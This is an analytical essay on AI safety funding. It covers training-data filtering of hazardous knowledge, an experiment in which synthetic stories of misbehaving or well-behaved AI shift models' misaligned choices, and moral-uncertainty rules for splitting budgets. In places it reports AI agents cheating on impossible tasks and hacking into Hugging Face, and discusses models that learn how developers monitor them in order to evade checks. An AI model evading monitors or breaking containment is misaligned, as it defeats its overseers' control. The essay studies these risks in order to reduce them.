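Filtering training data by whole documents may be too coarse, since a harmless article can contain a few dangerous sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of about 30.

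The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because developers hope to use the method on far larger models. However, filtered models still got better at medicine as they grew, only more slowly than unfiltered ones. Restoring the knowledge of larger models also took a smaller share of the computing power originally used to train them. The advantage over unlearning depended heavily on the type of filter. To make the largest model match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

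*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. During pretraining, the method repeatedly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text, while the model learned normally from everything else. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore performance as they would have needed after filtering alone. Nobody has yet shown that this works for weapons knowledge, or in a model large enough to be dangerous.

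The Chinese company Moonshot has tried filtering at full commercial scale. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, before a planned release of its weights in November 2026. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, versus 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, but it still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures.

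A drop of 9.5 points is small compared with the result in *Deep Ignorance*, where scores were near chance. The difference in subject matter may explain part of this. Facts about a particular virus come from a fairly small set of documents, whereas much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. A 3-trillion-parameter model may also be better at filling gaps in its knowledge.

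### Fewer means of harm

The agents that broke into Hugging Face succeeded because they were good at hacking. A model without that skill would have been less dangerous on the same impossible tasks, even if it were just as inclined to cheat. Filtering could therefore reduce misalignment risk without anyone having to detect or correct a model's goals. O'Brien (2026) argues this for hacking in particular, because many AI control measures rely on computer security, and a model that knows less about how to break that security would be easier to contain.

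Knowledge of safety research may be dangerous in the same way. A misaligned model that has learned how developers monitor and test their systems can more easily evade those checks. O'Brien points out that, without filtering, future models will learn from detailed post-mortems of the Hugging Face attack. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research that describes effective ways for an AI system to scheme, deceive or exploit its grader.

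Companies are reluctant to remove the skills that matter most for these risks. Programming ability is among their models' main selling points, and a model needs some knowledge of safety research to help with it. A company can remove knowledge of how to culture viruses with almost no commercial loss, but doing so does little to prevent a model from attacking computers.

### Stories about misbehaving AI

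A model might also learn from its training text how AI systems are supposed to behave. If most of what it reads about them is science fiction and warnings of treachery, it may behave the same way. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their texts about AI (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026). They trained one on ordinary data. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with fiction about hostile machines. The removed text made up about 9 percent of the main training data. They trained the other two on ordinary data plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

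Each model then faced thousands of scenarios and chose between two actions in each, such as making its successor loyal to itself or to its developers. The scenarios were split into two sets, and the artificial documents dealt with situations like those in only one set.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
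| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the texts helped, but adding good examples helped much more and didn't require finding every bad one. The benefit also lasted through later training in helpfulness and safety. When both models were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary one. Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

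Bad examples had a less predictable effect. After the same later training, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make such behaviour easier to train away. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in other researchers' work on toxic language, where filtering sometimes left models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents, but not for general tendencies, which it can learn from almost any text.

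Choosing an answer in a short quiz is also much easier than behaving well through a long task under pressure to succeed. O'Brien, who worked on the experiment, reports that the good examples did not prevent the broad misalignment that appears when someone fine-tunes a model on harmful advice. So the documents changed the model's starting tendencies, but later training could still change them again.

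### Looking up or working out what is missing

An agent with a search engine can find much of what its developer filtered out of its training data. In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* argued that this danger was limited, since people can find and read the same pages without a model's help. O'Brien has since changed his mind. He can program, but AI agents that work around the clock still help him enormously, and he expects them to help attackers similarly. He now considers filtering insufficient for open models, worries that his paper was "too rosy", and calls Moonshot's results weak.

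A capable model might also reconstruct the knowledge without looking anything up. One critic who replied to O'Brien pointed out that a user could still ask a model with no information about bombs to design a compact device that releases a lot of energy very quickly. If the model understands physics and chemistry well enough, it may work out the answer. The only sure way to prevent this would be to weaken its general science knowledge or reasoning, which make it useful. Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that a large enough model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

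These objections are less serious for a model that its developer hosts. An agent that has to search for each step, or reason it out at length, gives a monitor more chances to detect misuse. But monitors that can stop an agent from using information it finds might also stop it from using information it learned in training, so filtering adds less where other safeguards are strong. It adds most to open models, where an attacker can remove the monitor and supply the missing documents. But, as with jailbreak defences, one developer's filtering achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model without removing the dangerous knowledge.

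### The cost to defenders

The same virology helps people design both vaccines and weapons, and a programmer who can't recognise an attack will struggle to repair the flaw behind it. Bengio and colleagues list filtering errors and lower-quality training data among the method's drawbacks. In the token experiment, removing medicine slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but didn't affect their knowledge of other subjects.

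A company can limit this loss by keeping two versions of a hosted model, one for the public and one for vetted specialists. Rathi and Radford think a developer could add the missing material back fairly cheaply after the main training, and removable modules would make this cheaper still. Neither solution works for open models, because a specialist could pass on a copy with the knowledge restored as easily as any other file. Laboratories and small organisations that depend on open models to secure their own systems lose the most. The loss seems acceptable for knowledge that few people need and that could kill millions, but it is much harder to justify for most of computer security.

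### Value at different severity ratios

Arguments that AI could cause human extinction mostly concern systems far more capable than people. Human scientists worked out the hazardous knowledge themselves, so a superintelligence could presumably rediscover it, and removing a few million documents from its training data would hardly delay it. Filtering might still help contain the weaker systems that come first. It could also save many lives from misuse if it kept an open model from guiding a small group through making a pathogen.

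Suppose, generously, that a programme to remove weapons knowledge from models lowers the chance of mass death by 80 in a million, and that the best specialised project lowers it by 100 in a million. If one misuse catastrophe in a thousand kills everyone, the programme also lowers the chance of extinction by 0.08 in a million, compared with 2 in a million for the best project against extinction. The programme therefore achieves 0.8 of the best project's reduction in mass death risk and 0.04 of the best project's reduction in extinction risk. These fractions add up to 0.84, short of the 1 needed to pass the test for research that serves both risks. To pass, the programme would have to reduce extinction risk by a fifth as much as the best project does, and most of that reduction would have to come from limiting what weaker misaligned systems can do.

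With these figures, a funder with a severity ratio of 10 who supports removing weapons knowledge gets 81 percent of what the best project would achieve, and one with a ratio of 60 gets 71 percent. The share falls to 44 percent at a ratio of 100, which is the ratio for someone who values the long future but sees a 1 percent chance that mass death would ruin it. At a ratio of 10 million, the share is 4 percent. Removing weapons knowledge is therefore a strong choice for people who count deaths but a poor one for people who care almost only about extinction.

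Those people have more reason to fund experiments on how training texts shape a model's conduct, which address its tendencies rather than its knowledge. Adding examples of good conduct is cheap, and most of the benefit came from adding them in the last tenth of pretraining. Before paying for more than experiments, they would want evidence that the effect lasts in a capable agent after heavy reinforcement learning.

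## Dividing a budget between worldviews that disagree

A foundation whose staff disagree about how much worse extinction is than mass death still has to divide its money. A single donor who can't settle on a severity ratio has much the same problem, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. They have proposed several rules for handling it, and the choice of rule can change where the entire budget goes.

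This example uses the three projects from the earlier test. Spending the full budget on M lowers the chance of mass death by 100 in a million. Spending it on A lowers the chance of extinction by 2 in a million. Spending it on D lowers the chance of mass death by 60 in a million and the chance of extinction by 1.5 in a million. Suppose a foundation is 60 percent confident in a worldview where only people alive today count (R = 10), 30 percent confident in one where human life continues for four more centuries (R = 60), and 10 percent confident in one where it has a very long future (R = 10 million). These percentages are invented, and the calculations assume constant returns unless noted.

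### Backing the likeliest view

The simplest rule is to follow whichever moral theory seems most likely to be true. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) calls this My Favourite Theory. Under this rule, the foundation would spend everything on M.

But the answer depends on how one counts theories. If the foundation split its 60 percent evenly among three versions of the present-people view, all with an R of 10, each version would have only 20 percent. The four-century view would become the favourite and the money would go to D, although the foundation would still be 60 percent sure that M was better.

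My Favourite Option avoids this by choosing the project that is most likely to be best, whatever the reason, so it selects M however finely the foundation divides its theories. But the rule ignores the stakes. Someone who was 51 percent sure that M was slightly better than A, and 49 percent sure that it was vastly worse, would still have to choose M.

### Maximising expected value

To account for the stakes, the foundation could multiply each project's value under each worldview by its confidence in that worldview, add up the results, and choose the project with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness.

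If value is measured in units of one mass-casualty catastrophe, as before, the foundation's average R is (0.6 × 10) + (0.3 × 60) + (0.1 × 10 million), or about a million. A is then worth about 2 million, D about 1.5 million and M 100, so the whole budget goes to A. The long-future view would still decide the outcome even if the foundation's confidence in it fell to one in 100,000. Critics call this fanaticism, because an extreme claim can determine a decision even if hardly anyone believes it.

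Defenders reply that people should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, where a small chance of a very large loss can justify a precaution. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, question the analogy because moral theories may have no common unit, whereas a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars. Newberry and Ord also dislike fanaticism, but they cite work by Nick Beckstead showing that any alternative must either be too timid about large stakes or sometimes prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

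Someone could also reject the enormous R. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses views on which extra wellbeing adds less and less value as the total approaches an upper limit. If extinction could never be worse than the loss of 100 billion lives, the long-future view would have an R of 125 instead of 10 million. The foundation's average R would fall to about 37, and D would be the best choice. But if the foundation also allowed a one-in-100,000 chance that value has no limit, A would again be the best choice.

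### Choosing a common scale

A's win depends on an assumption about units. The calculation treated a mass-casualty catastrophe as equally bad under every worldview and let the badness of extinction vary. If the foundation instead held the badness of extinction constant and let that of a mass-casualty catastrophe vary, M would be worth 6.5, D 5.4 and A 2, and the whole budget would go to M under the same rule and opinions.

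Using mass-casualty catastrophes as the unit of measurement seems more natural for these worldviews, because they agree about the value of people alive today and disagree about everyone else. It is harder to justify when comparing the views of, say, a utilitarian and someone who objects to killing whatever the consequences.

A foundation that doubts the worldviews share any true common unit can give them equal influence by rescaling each one's project scores. Under each worldview, the best available project scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the remaining project falls in between.

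| Project | R = 10 | R = 60 | R = 10⁷ | Average weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.69 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

D now wins comfortably. But adding an option that nobody wants can change scores of this kind. Suppose the foundation is 72 percent confident in the present-people view and 28 percent in the long-future view. M then scores 0.72 and narrowly beats D, which scores about 0.71. If the foundation adds the option of burning the money, that becomes the worst option, D's score rises to 0.75, and D beats M. It is absurd for the option of burning money to affect which research the foundation funds.

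The foundation could reduce this problem by setting the scale once, using every project it might realistically fund. Newberry and Ord report that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance of each theory's scores, which makes the result depend less on the two extremes. In the 60–30–10 case, D also wins by that method. But scores based on variance can still change when the list of options changes.

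### Giving each view a share

A large foundation may prefer to fund several worldviews at once. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explained why Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, did so. Its policy was to put significant resources behind every worldview it found highly plausible, without committing to equal shares. Karnofsky thought this made sense only if there was great uncertainty about which worldview was right and if putting all the money behind one would bring strongly diminishing returns. He didn't recommend it to someone giving $100,000 a year.

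His own example of the opposing case is campaigns to free hens from cages. He estimates that they would do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as a leading malaria charity if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and no good if chickens don't matter. With a gap that large, even a 1 percent chance that chickens matter equally would favour spending everything on the campaigns.

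Karnofsky replied that diminishing returns can outweigh a moderate gap. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk, ten times as much money might do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under one of them and 1 unit under each of the others. Spending the whole budget on the best one does 10 units of good, while an even split does 5 + 9 = 14. Spending everything on the best worldview does more good only if it offers more than nine times as much as each of the others. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails when the opportunities under one worldview are orders of magnitude better. It therefore fails here if the long-future view's enormous stakes count in full.

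His other main argument doesn't require comparing the stakes. If people with different values negotiated before knowing which of them would be rich, they might agree that whoever became rich would put some money into the others' favourite causes. Given his guess about returns, the rich person would lose at most about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, while the others would gain a great deal. A foundation could honour that agreement even though nobody made it. Critics can fairly ask why an imaginary contract should bind anyone who believes the other causes are thousands of times less important.

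Kaczmarek and colleagues examine an exact version of the idea, which they call Proportionality. Under it, a donor with x percent confidence in a theory spends x percent of the money as that theory recommends. In the example, M gets 60 percent of the budget, D gets 30 percent and A gets 10 percent. Together they lower the chance of mass death by 78 in a million and the chance of extinction by 0.65 in a million.

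All three worldviews should reject that split. Giving 45 percent to M and 55 percent to D would lower the chance of mass death by the same amount, 78, and the chance of extinction by more, 0.825. With these figures and constant returns, no efficient plan funds both M and A, because moving some money from each to D always gives a better result. With strongly diminishing returns, a plan that funds all three can be efficient.

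Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a worse failure of the same kind. Ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and a flood is coming. According to one moral theory, a pile of bricks should be used to protect the giraffes, and according to the other, the canaries. Splitting the bricks between the shafts would kill every animal. Giving each theory a share therefore makes sense only if somebody checks what the shares achieve together.

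### A parliament and a bargain

Newberry and Ord propose an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to compromise with small groups. The option with the most votes actually wins, so a fringe option can't be chosen by luck.

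If the foundation's delegates all voted for their favourite projects, there would be a 60 percent chance of M, a 30 percent chance of D and a 10 percent chance of A. Every worldview would do better on average if the budget were split 45–55 between M and D, so the delegates have reason to agree on something like that. The long-future delegates can't take over by insisting that their cause matters a million times more, because they have only 10 percent of the votes.

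The main theoretical objection is that majority votes can form a cycle. If three equal parties rank three options X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. This can't happen with M, A and D among people who disagree only about R, because a cycle requires each option to be somebody's last choice. D is never last, since it is better than M at any R above about 27 and better than A at any R below 120.

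A more practical difficulty is deciding how many grants the parliament should consider at once. If it considers each grant separately, delegates can't concede a decision they care little about in return for one they care a lot about. If it considers all future grants together, the problem becomes too complicated to solve.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the debate with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. It selects the plan that maximises

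(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × (u₃ − d₃)^p₃

Each u is the plan's value under one worldview, each d is the value under that worldview if the negotiations fail, and each p is the foundation's confidence in that worldview. The values don't need a common unit, because using larger or smaller units for one worldview multiplies every plan's result by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged.

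The formula needs a fallback for failed negotiations, and an imaginary negotiation doesn't determine what that should be. If the fallback is a lottery among the favourite projects, the formula gives 52 percent of the budget to M and 48 percent to D. If the fallback is to leave the money unspent, D gets everything. Supporters of the present-people view can hold out for more under the lottery because it already serves that view well.

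Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also give an example with two theories, in which each theory's favourite option scores 1 on that theory and 0 on the other, and a compromise scores 0.7 on both. Bargaining from the worst outcome for each theory selects the compromise whenever confidence in each theory is between 30 and 70 percent. Maximising expected value on the same scale selects it over the same range, so bargaining isn't the only way to reach a compromise. In a later working paper, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism but still tentatively preferred expected value. The published version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* calls it an open question whether bargaining is better than expected value with suitably scaled theories.

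### Limiting the worst loss

A foundation that can't say how confident it is in each worldview can calculate what percentage of the best possible result each plan would lose at each R, then pick the plan whose largest loss is smallest. If R could be any value from 10 up, that plan is to spend everything on D, which never loses more than 25 percent. Adding any M would increase the loss at very high R, and adding any A would increase it at an R of 10.

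The table compares this rule with the others in the 60–30–10 case. The last three columns give each plan's value as a percentage of the highest value possible under that column's worldview.

| Rule | Plan | R = 10 | R = 60 | R = 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back the likeliest view | All M | 100% | 67% | almost 0% |
| Maximise expected value, in units of mass death | All A | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Maximise expected value, after rescaling | All D | 75% | 100% | 75% |
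| Give shares in proportion to confidence | 60% M, 30% D, 10% A | 84.5% | 78% | 32.5% |
| Bargain, with a lottery as the fallback | 52% M, 48% D | 88% | 83% | 36% |
| Limit the worst loss | All D | 75% | 100% | 75% |

Limiting the worst loss has an obvious flaw because it ignores how confident the funder is in each view. A foundation 99 percent sure of the present-people view would still give up a quarter of what it could achieve for the sake of a view it almost rejects. The rule is easier to defend for a group in which each member holds a firm view and can veto the plan, though the group still has to decide which views deserve a veto.

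### Two funders who don't cooperate

Now suppose that two funders each control half the money. One has an R of 10, and the other counts only extinction. Each can spend its half on its own specialised project or on D. In the table, the first number in each cell is the total value to the funder with an R of 10, and the second is the reduction in extinction risk, in chances per million.

| | Extinction-only funder backs A | Extinction-only funder backs D |
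|---|---|---|
| **R = 10 funder backs M** | 60 and 1 | 87.5 and 0.75 |
| **R = 10 funder backs D** | 47.5 and 1.75 | 75 and 1.5 |

For example, if both specialise, spending half the budget on M lowers the chance of mass death by 50, and spending the other half on A lowers the chance of extinction by 1. If R is 10, the total value is 50 + (10 × 1) = 60.

Each funder does better by specialising, whatever the other does. The funder with an R of 10 gets 60 rather than 47.5 if the other backs A, and 87.5 rather than 75 if the other backs D. The extinction-only funder gets 1 rather than 0.75 if the other specialises, and 1.75 rather than 1.5 if the other backs D. But if both specialise, they get 60 and 1, whereas they would get 75 and 1.5 if both backed D. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though both funders are trying to make the world safer and neither is wrong about the facts.

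Kaczmarek and colleagues describe the same problem for a single donor, Jane, who is torn between a theory that favours creating more people and one that opposes it. If she divides her savings between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel out, though malaria nets would have done some good according to both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should give everything to the nets. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, sets out a rule for such cases that treats theories as agents, each controlling resources in proportion to one's confidence in it, which then bargain with each other.

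If the two funders bargain with equal weights, and would spend separately if they failed to agree, they end up with a joint fund that spends everything on D. Other deals would also leave both better off than specialising. The R = 10 funder would do best from a fund that gave just over two-thirds to D and the rest to M, while the other would do best from one that gave about three-quarters to D and the rest to A. They could therefore still disagree about which deal to choose, and hard bargaining could delay or destroy the agreement.

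### Making a deal hold

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) studies exchanges that people can make because their moral views differ. In its example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. Because their gifts would roughly cancel out, they agree to give both sums to Oxfam, which each considers a better use of the money. The same logic applies to two AI safety funders, though they have less to gain from a deal because money for reducing misuse doesn't cancel out money for reducing misalignment.

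Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Each side has to know that the other is keeping its promise, which he calls factual trust. Funders can publish their grants and renew the deal each year, so anyone who cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. They can also place money in escrow and forfeit it if they break the agreement. A joint fund gives stronger assurance, because both sides pay in before anyone makes a grant, and its rules can restrict the money to research that passes an agreed test.

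Counterfactual trust, each side's belief that the other would have acted differently without the deal, is harder to establish. A funder with an R of 60 would back D anyway, but might pretend to favour M to win concessions. Someone who pays into a joint fund could also quietly cut other grants for similar work. No contract can prove what a funder would otherwise have done. Ord suggests that short agreements between people who know each other's character reduce the problem, and a record of past grants would help too.

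A website called Repledge tried to create a market for such deals before the 2012 US presidential election. It would have matched donations to the two main parties and sent the matched money to charities instead. The site closed before it made any trades, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law. A joint research fund wouldn't face those rules, but the episode shows that a deal that benefits both sides may fail for legal or administrative reasons.

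Ord warns that a moral trade is sure to look good only to the people who make it. Here, outsiders with other severity ratios would also benefit. Separate spending lowers the chance of mass death by 50 in a million and the chance of extinction by 1 in a million, while a joint fund for D lowers them by 60 and 1.5. For someone with an R of 60, the total value rises from 110 to 150. If D narrowly failed the test for research that addresses both risks, cooperating on it would make both funders feel accommodating but produce no such gain.

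### When the facts are uncertain too

The figures for M, A and D are averages over uncertain outcomes, and some donors also care about how widely those outcomes vary. Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to ignore this variation. A foundation whose grants achieve nothing suffers no special harm, whereas an investor who loses everything goes bankrupt. A donor who dislikes risk should be clear about which risk. Donors who fear having achieved nothing will favour dependable projects or spread the money around. If they instead fear the worst outcomes for the world, they will give more weight to extinction, which has the same effect as raising R.

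Funders can also pay to reduce their uncertainty. Suppose D is a monitoring method with a 50 percent chance of working on misaligned models. If it works, it lowers the chance of extinction by 3 in a million, and if it doesn't, it has no effect. The average reduction is 1.5 in a million, so the extinction-only funder prefers A. If an experiment could first reveal whether D works, that funder would buy D half the time and A the other half, for an average of 2.5 in a million. The experiment would be worth up to 20 percent of the funder's budget.

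The result wouldn't change what the R = 10 funder buys, because it values M at 100 and D at no more than 90. But that funder still has a reason to help pay for the experiment. If neither funder expects a deal, a good result would lead the other to switch from A to D, which would raise the total value to the R = 10 funder from 60 to 95. This is another reason to test whether defences against jailbreaks, for instance, also work against misaligned models.

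AI control may do little against superintelligence, and no experiment can settle quickly enough how capable AI will become. Suppose D lowers extinction risk by 1.5 in a million if weaker systems pose much of the danger, and has no effect otherwise. At even odds, its average effect is 0.75 in a million. D's two fractions in the test are then 0.6 and 0.375, which add up to just under one, so D fails. It passes only if the funder thinks the chance that weaker systems pose much of the danger is above 53 percent. Two people with the same R can therefore disagree about D because one expects superintelligence to cause nearly all the danger and the other doesn't.

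Some people doubt that preventing extinction is good, perhaps because they give priority to reducing suffering and fear that a civilisation spread across space would contain an enormous amount of it. Suppose one of them thought extinction neither good nor bad overall, but still wanted to prevent mass death. D would give that person only 60 percent of the best possible result. A foundation that wanted to limit the worst loss for this person too would give about 87 percent to D and 13 percent to M, and its largest loss would rise from 25 to 35 percent. People with such views may still have reason to support alignment research, because a misaligned AI system might itself cause vast suffering.

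For those who do value the long future, *Beyond Existential Risk* adds an action's existential impact to its trajectory impact:

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript 1 means with the action and 0 means without it. Suppose P₀ is 90 percent and A raises it by 2 in a million. If A also lowered K by 2.3 parts in a million, perhaps by making a permanent dictatorship slightly stronger, it would do more harm than good. Nobody can measure an effect that small. A funder with a very high R therefore has to rely on judgement about whether a project helps at all, so expected value estimates are less precise than they appear.

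### How funders divide their money

Philanthropists haven't adopted any of these rules exactly. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, as donors who have promised to give away billions of dollars, apparently following Proportionality. In 2016, Karnofsky described a looser approach at Open Philanthropy, which funded each cause until returns fell sharply or the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. Staff compared grants with giving cash directly to poor people where possible, and otherwise relied on questions such as whether a grant would strengthen a field. Karnofsky acknowledged that the foundation had no detailed framework for weighing worldviews against each other.

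Two years later, Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed dividing the foundation's capital into "buckets", one for each worldview. The size of each bucket would depend on confidence in the worldview, how much was at stake according to it, and agreements about fairness. This combines elements of expected value, proportional shares and bargaining. It could recreate the two-funder problem inside one organisation if the people managing each bucket chose grants separately. But a foundation can solve that problem more easily than separate funders can, because its leaders can require that research serving both worldviews be funded from both buckets.

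Government institutes, by contrast, can spread their effort across dangers without declaring how much future generations matter. UK AISI, for example, works on misuse safeguards, AI control and alignment. If Shulman and Thornley are right that concern for present citizens justifies most of the same spending, a government can postpone that question for some time.

Funders and researchers who focus on the long future have recently shifted their priorities towards human misuse of power. MacAskill polled 16 summit participants in February 2026 and reported consistent results under Hutchinson's post. He asked them to rank nine areas by where they would assign one highly capable person who could work productively on anything.

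| Place | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | Concentration of human power through AI |
| 2 | Misaligned AI systems that seek power |
| 3 (tie) | AI's effect on knowledge, coordination and decision-making |
| 3 (tie) | Governance after human-level AI |
| 5 | Biological risk |
| 6 | The character of AI systems |
| 7 | AI wellbeing and rights |
| 8 | Acausal trade |
| 9 | Governance of space |

The sample was small and probably unrepresentative. Respondents judged where one more person would help most, so an area could rank high because it is important, neglected or both. The ranking also isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget, because first place could be slightly better than fifth or a hundred times better.

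MacAskill's own explanation is neglect. He guessed that people in the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much quality-adjusted money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentration of power. Under Karnofsky's rule of thumb, ten times as much money does only twice as much good, so the next dollar in the larger field does a fifth as much good as the next dollar in the smaller one. At a hundred times as much money, it does a twenty-fifth as much. Work on concentration of power would then be the better use of the next dollar even if, at equal funding, it were several times less valuable than AI safety. Both inputs are guesses, but funders with very different severity ratios could check them by publishing what they already spend on each danger.
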